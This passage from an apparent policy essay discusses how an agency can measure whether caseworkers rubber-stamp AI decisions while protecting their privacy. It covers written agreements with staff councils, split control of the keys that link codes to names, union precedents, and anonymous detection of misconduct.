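Repeating the question weakens the protection if anyone can link a person's answers. Someone who never rubber-stamps has a 3% chance of answering "yes" five times in a row, whereas someone who does rubber-stamp will answer "yes" every time. For an office of 40, the method is probably not worth the trouble. Several agencies could use it in a joint survey that collects no names and keeps no record of who gave which answers.

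### What to settle before measurement begins

Caseworkers have little reason to answer honestly if they don't know what the agency will do with the results. In the call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, employers often consulted worker representatives only after deciding to adopt the AI, which left the representatives little room to influence pay or discipline. Workers seemed to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers need to bargain collectively over how such systems are designed and introduced, because hearing about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence.

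Before the agency collects anything new, it should therefore reach a written agreement with its staff council, which in some countries it needs by law anyway. The agreement should cover at least:

- the purpose of each kind of data, for example planted errors to estimate the detection rate of the whole office
- excluded uses, including pay, promotion, discipline and rankings, and any target for overrides or review times
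- who may see individual records, and how caseworkers can see and correct their own
- who controls the keys that link codes to names
- when the agency deletes each kind of data, including backups
- when both sides will review the arrangement, and how either can suspend it

These terms should be specific enough that reviewers can tell when one is broken. For example, if managers agree not to bring up override rates in appraisals, a caseworker will know if a manager does. "The agency will respect privacy" is too vague because it allows almost anything.

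The agency can share control of the keys so that nobody can look up a name alone. Suppose the password to the table of names is 7314. A program gives the staff council a random number, 2850, and gives the records officer the difference, 4464. Neither learns anything about the password from their own number, but they can recover it by adding the two. A real password would be much longer, and the agency would need a backup in case one side lost its number.

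Joint control also gives the staff council a veto, which it could use to protect a colleague who had taken bribes. The agreement could give both sides five working days to decide on a lookup and send disputes to an outside arbitrator.

Two existing agreements contain similar rules, though neither was written for people who review AI decisions. Under its national contract with the Teamsters union in the US, the delivery company UPS may not dismiss a driver solely because of location-tracking data unless the driver has been dishonest. UPS may still collect the data, so supervisors can use them to decide whom to watch. In Spain, Just Eat's 2021 agreement with the unions CCOO and UGT gives worker representatives information about the algorithms that organise deliveries and sets up a joint committee to discuss them.

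A good agreement cannot fix a poor measure, and nobody can predict exactly how people will respond, so the first review should come early, perhaps after one quarter. The medical-device company kept its demanding target for three months before changing its approach.

Aloisi and De Stefano report on an experiment in three German firms by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Consulting workers preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. Employers may worry that involving staff will slow them down or weaken the results, and this experiment makes it harder to argue that consultation must reduce efficiency. But three firms are too few to settle the matter, particularly in a country where many workplaces are used to works councils, and higher productivity does not mean that reviewers catch more errors.

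### The employer's case for names

The agency has good reasons to want individual results. If 16 of its 40 caseworkers miss every planted error, giving only those 16 a four-hour course would take 64 hours of staff time, compared with 160 for everyone. The other 24 might also resent sitting through a lesson they do not need.

The extra 96 hours are worth spending because they are a small amount for an office with 8,800 review hours a year, and the test is too small to identify the right 16 reliably. Bernstein and Li's experiment offers some support for showing caseworkers their own results privately, as suggested earlier, although supervisors in that experiment could also see the records. One participant said the data led people to conform rather than excel. Private results should therefore include the files and the mistakes, which would teach caseworkers more than a score.

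Misconduct is a stronger argument for identifying reviewers by name. A caseworker might approve friends' applications or sign hundreds of refusals without reading them, and applicants should not suffer to keep that caseworker anonymous. Complaints, appeals and payment checks will reveal some of these cases, but employers can fairly reply that others will stay hidden unless somebody examines each caseworker's decisions for patterns.

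Software could search for a few serious patterns that both sides defined in advance, such as a code with 50 refusals in a month and no documents opened. It would report the code without a name. The records officer and a staff representative would then check for innocent causes, such as a fault in the log or a caseworker who uses printouts, before deciding whether to combine their numbers and look up the name. The search would still miss some misconduct. For example, a caseworker could learn to open each file for a second before refusing it, but continuous monitoring would have trouble catching that person too.
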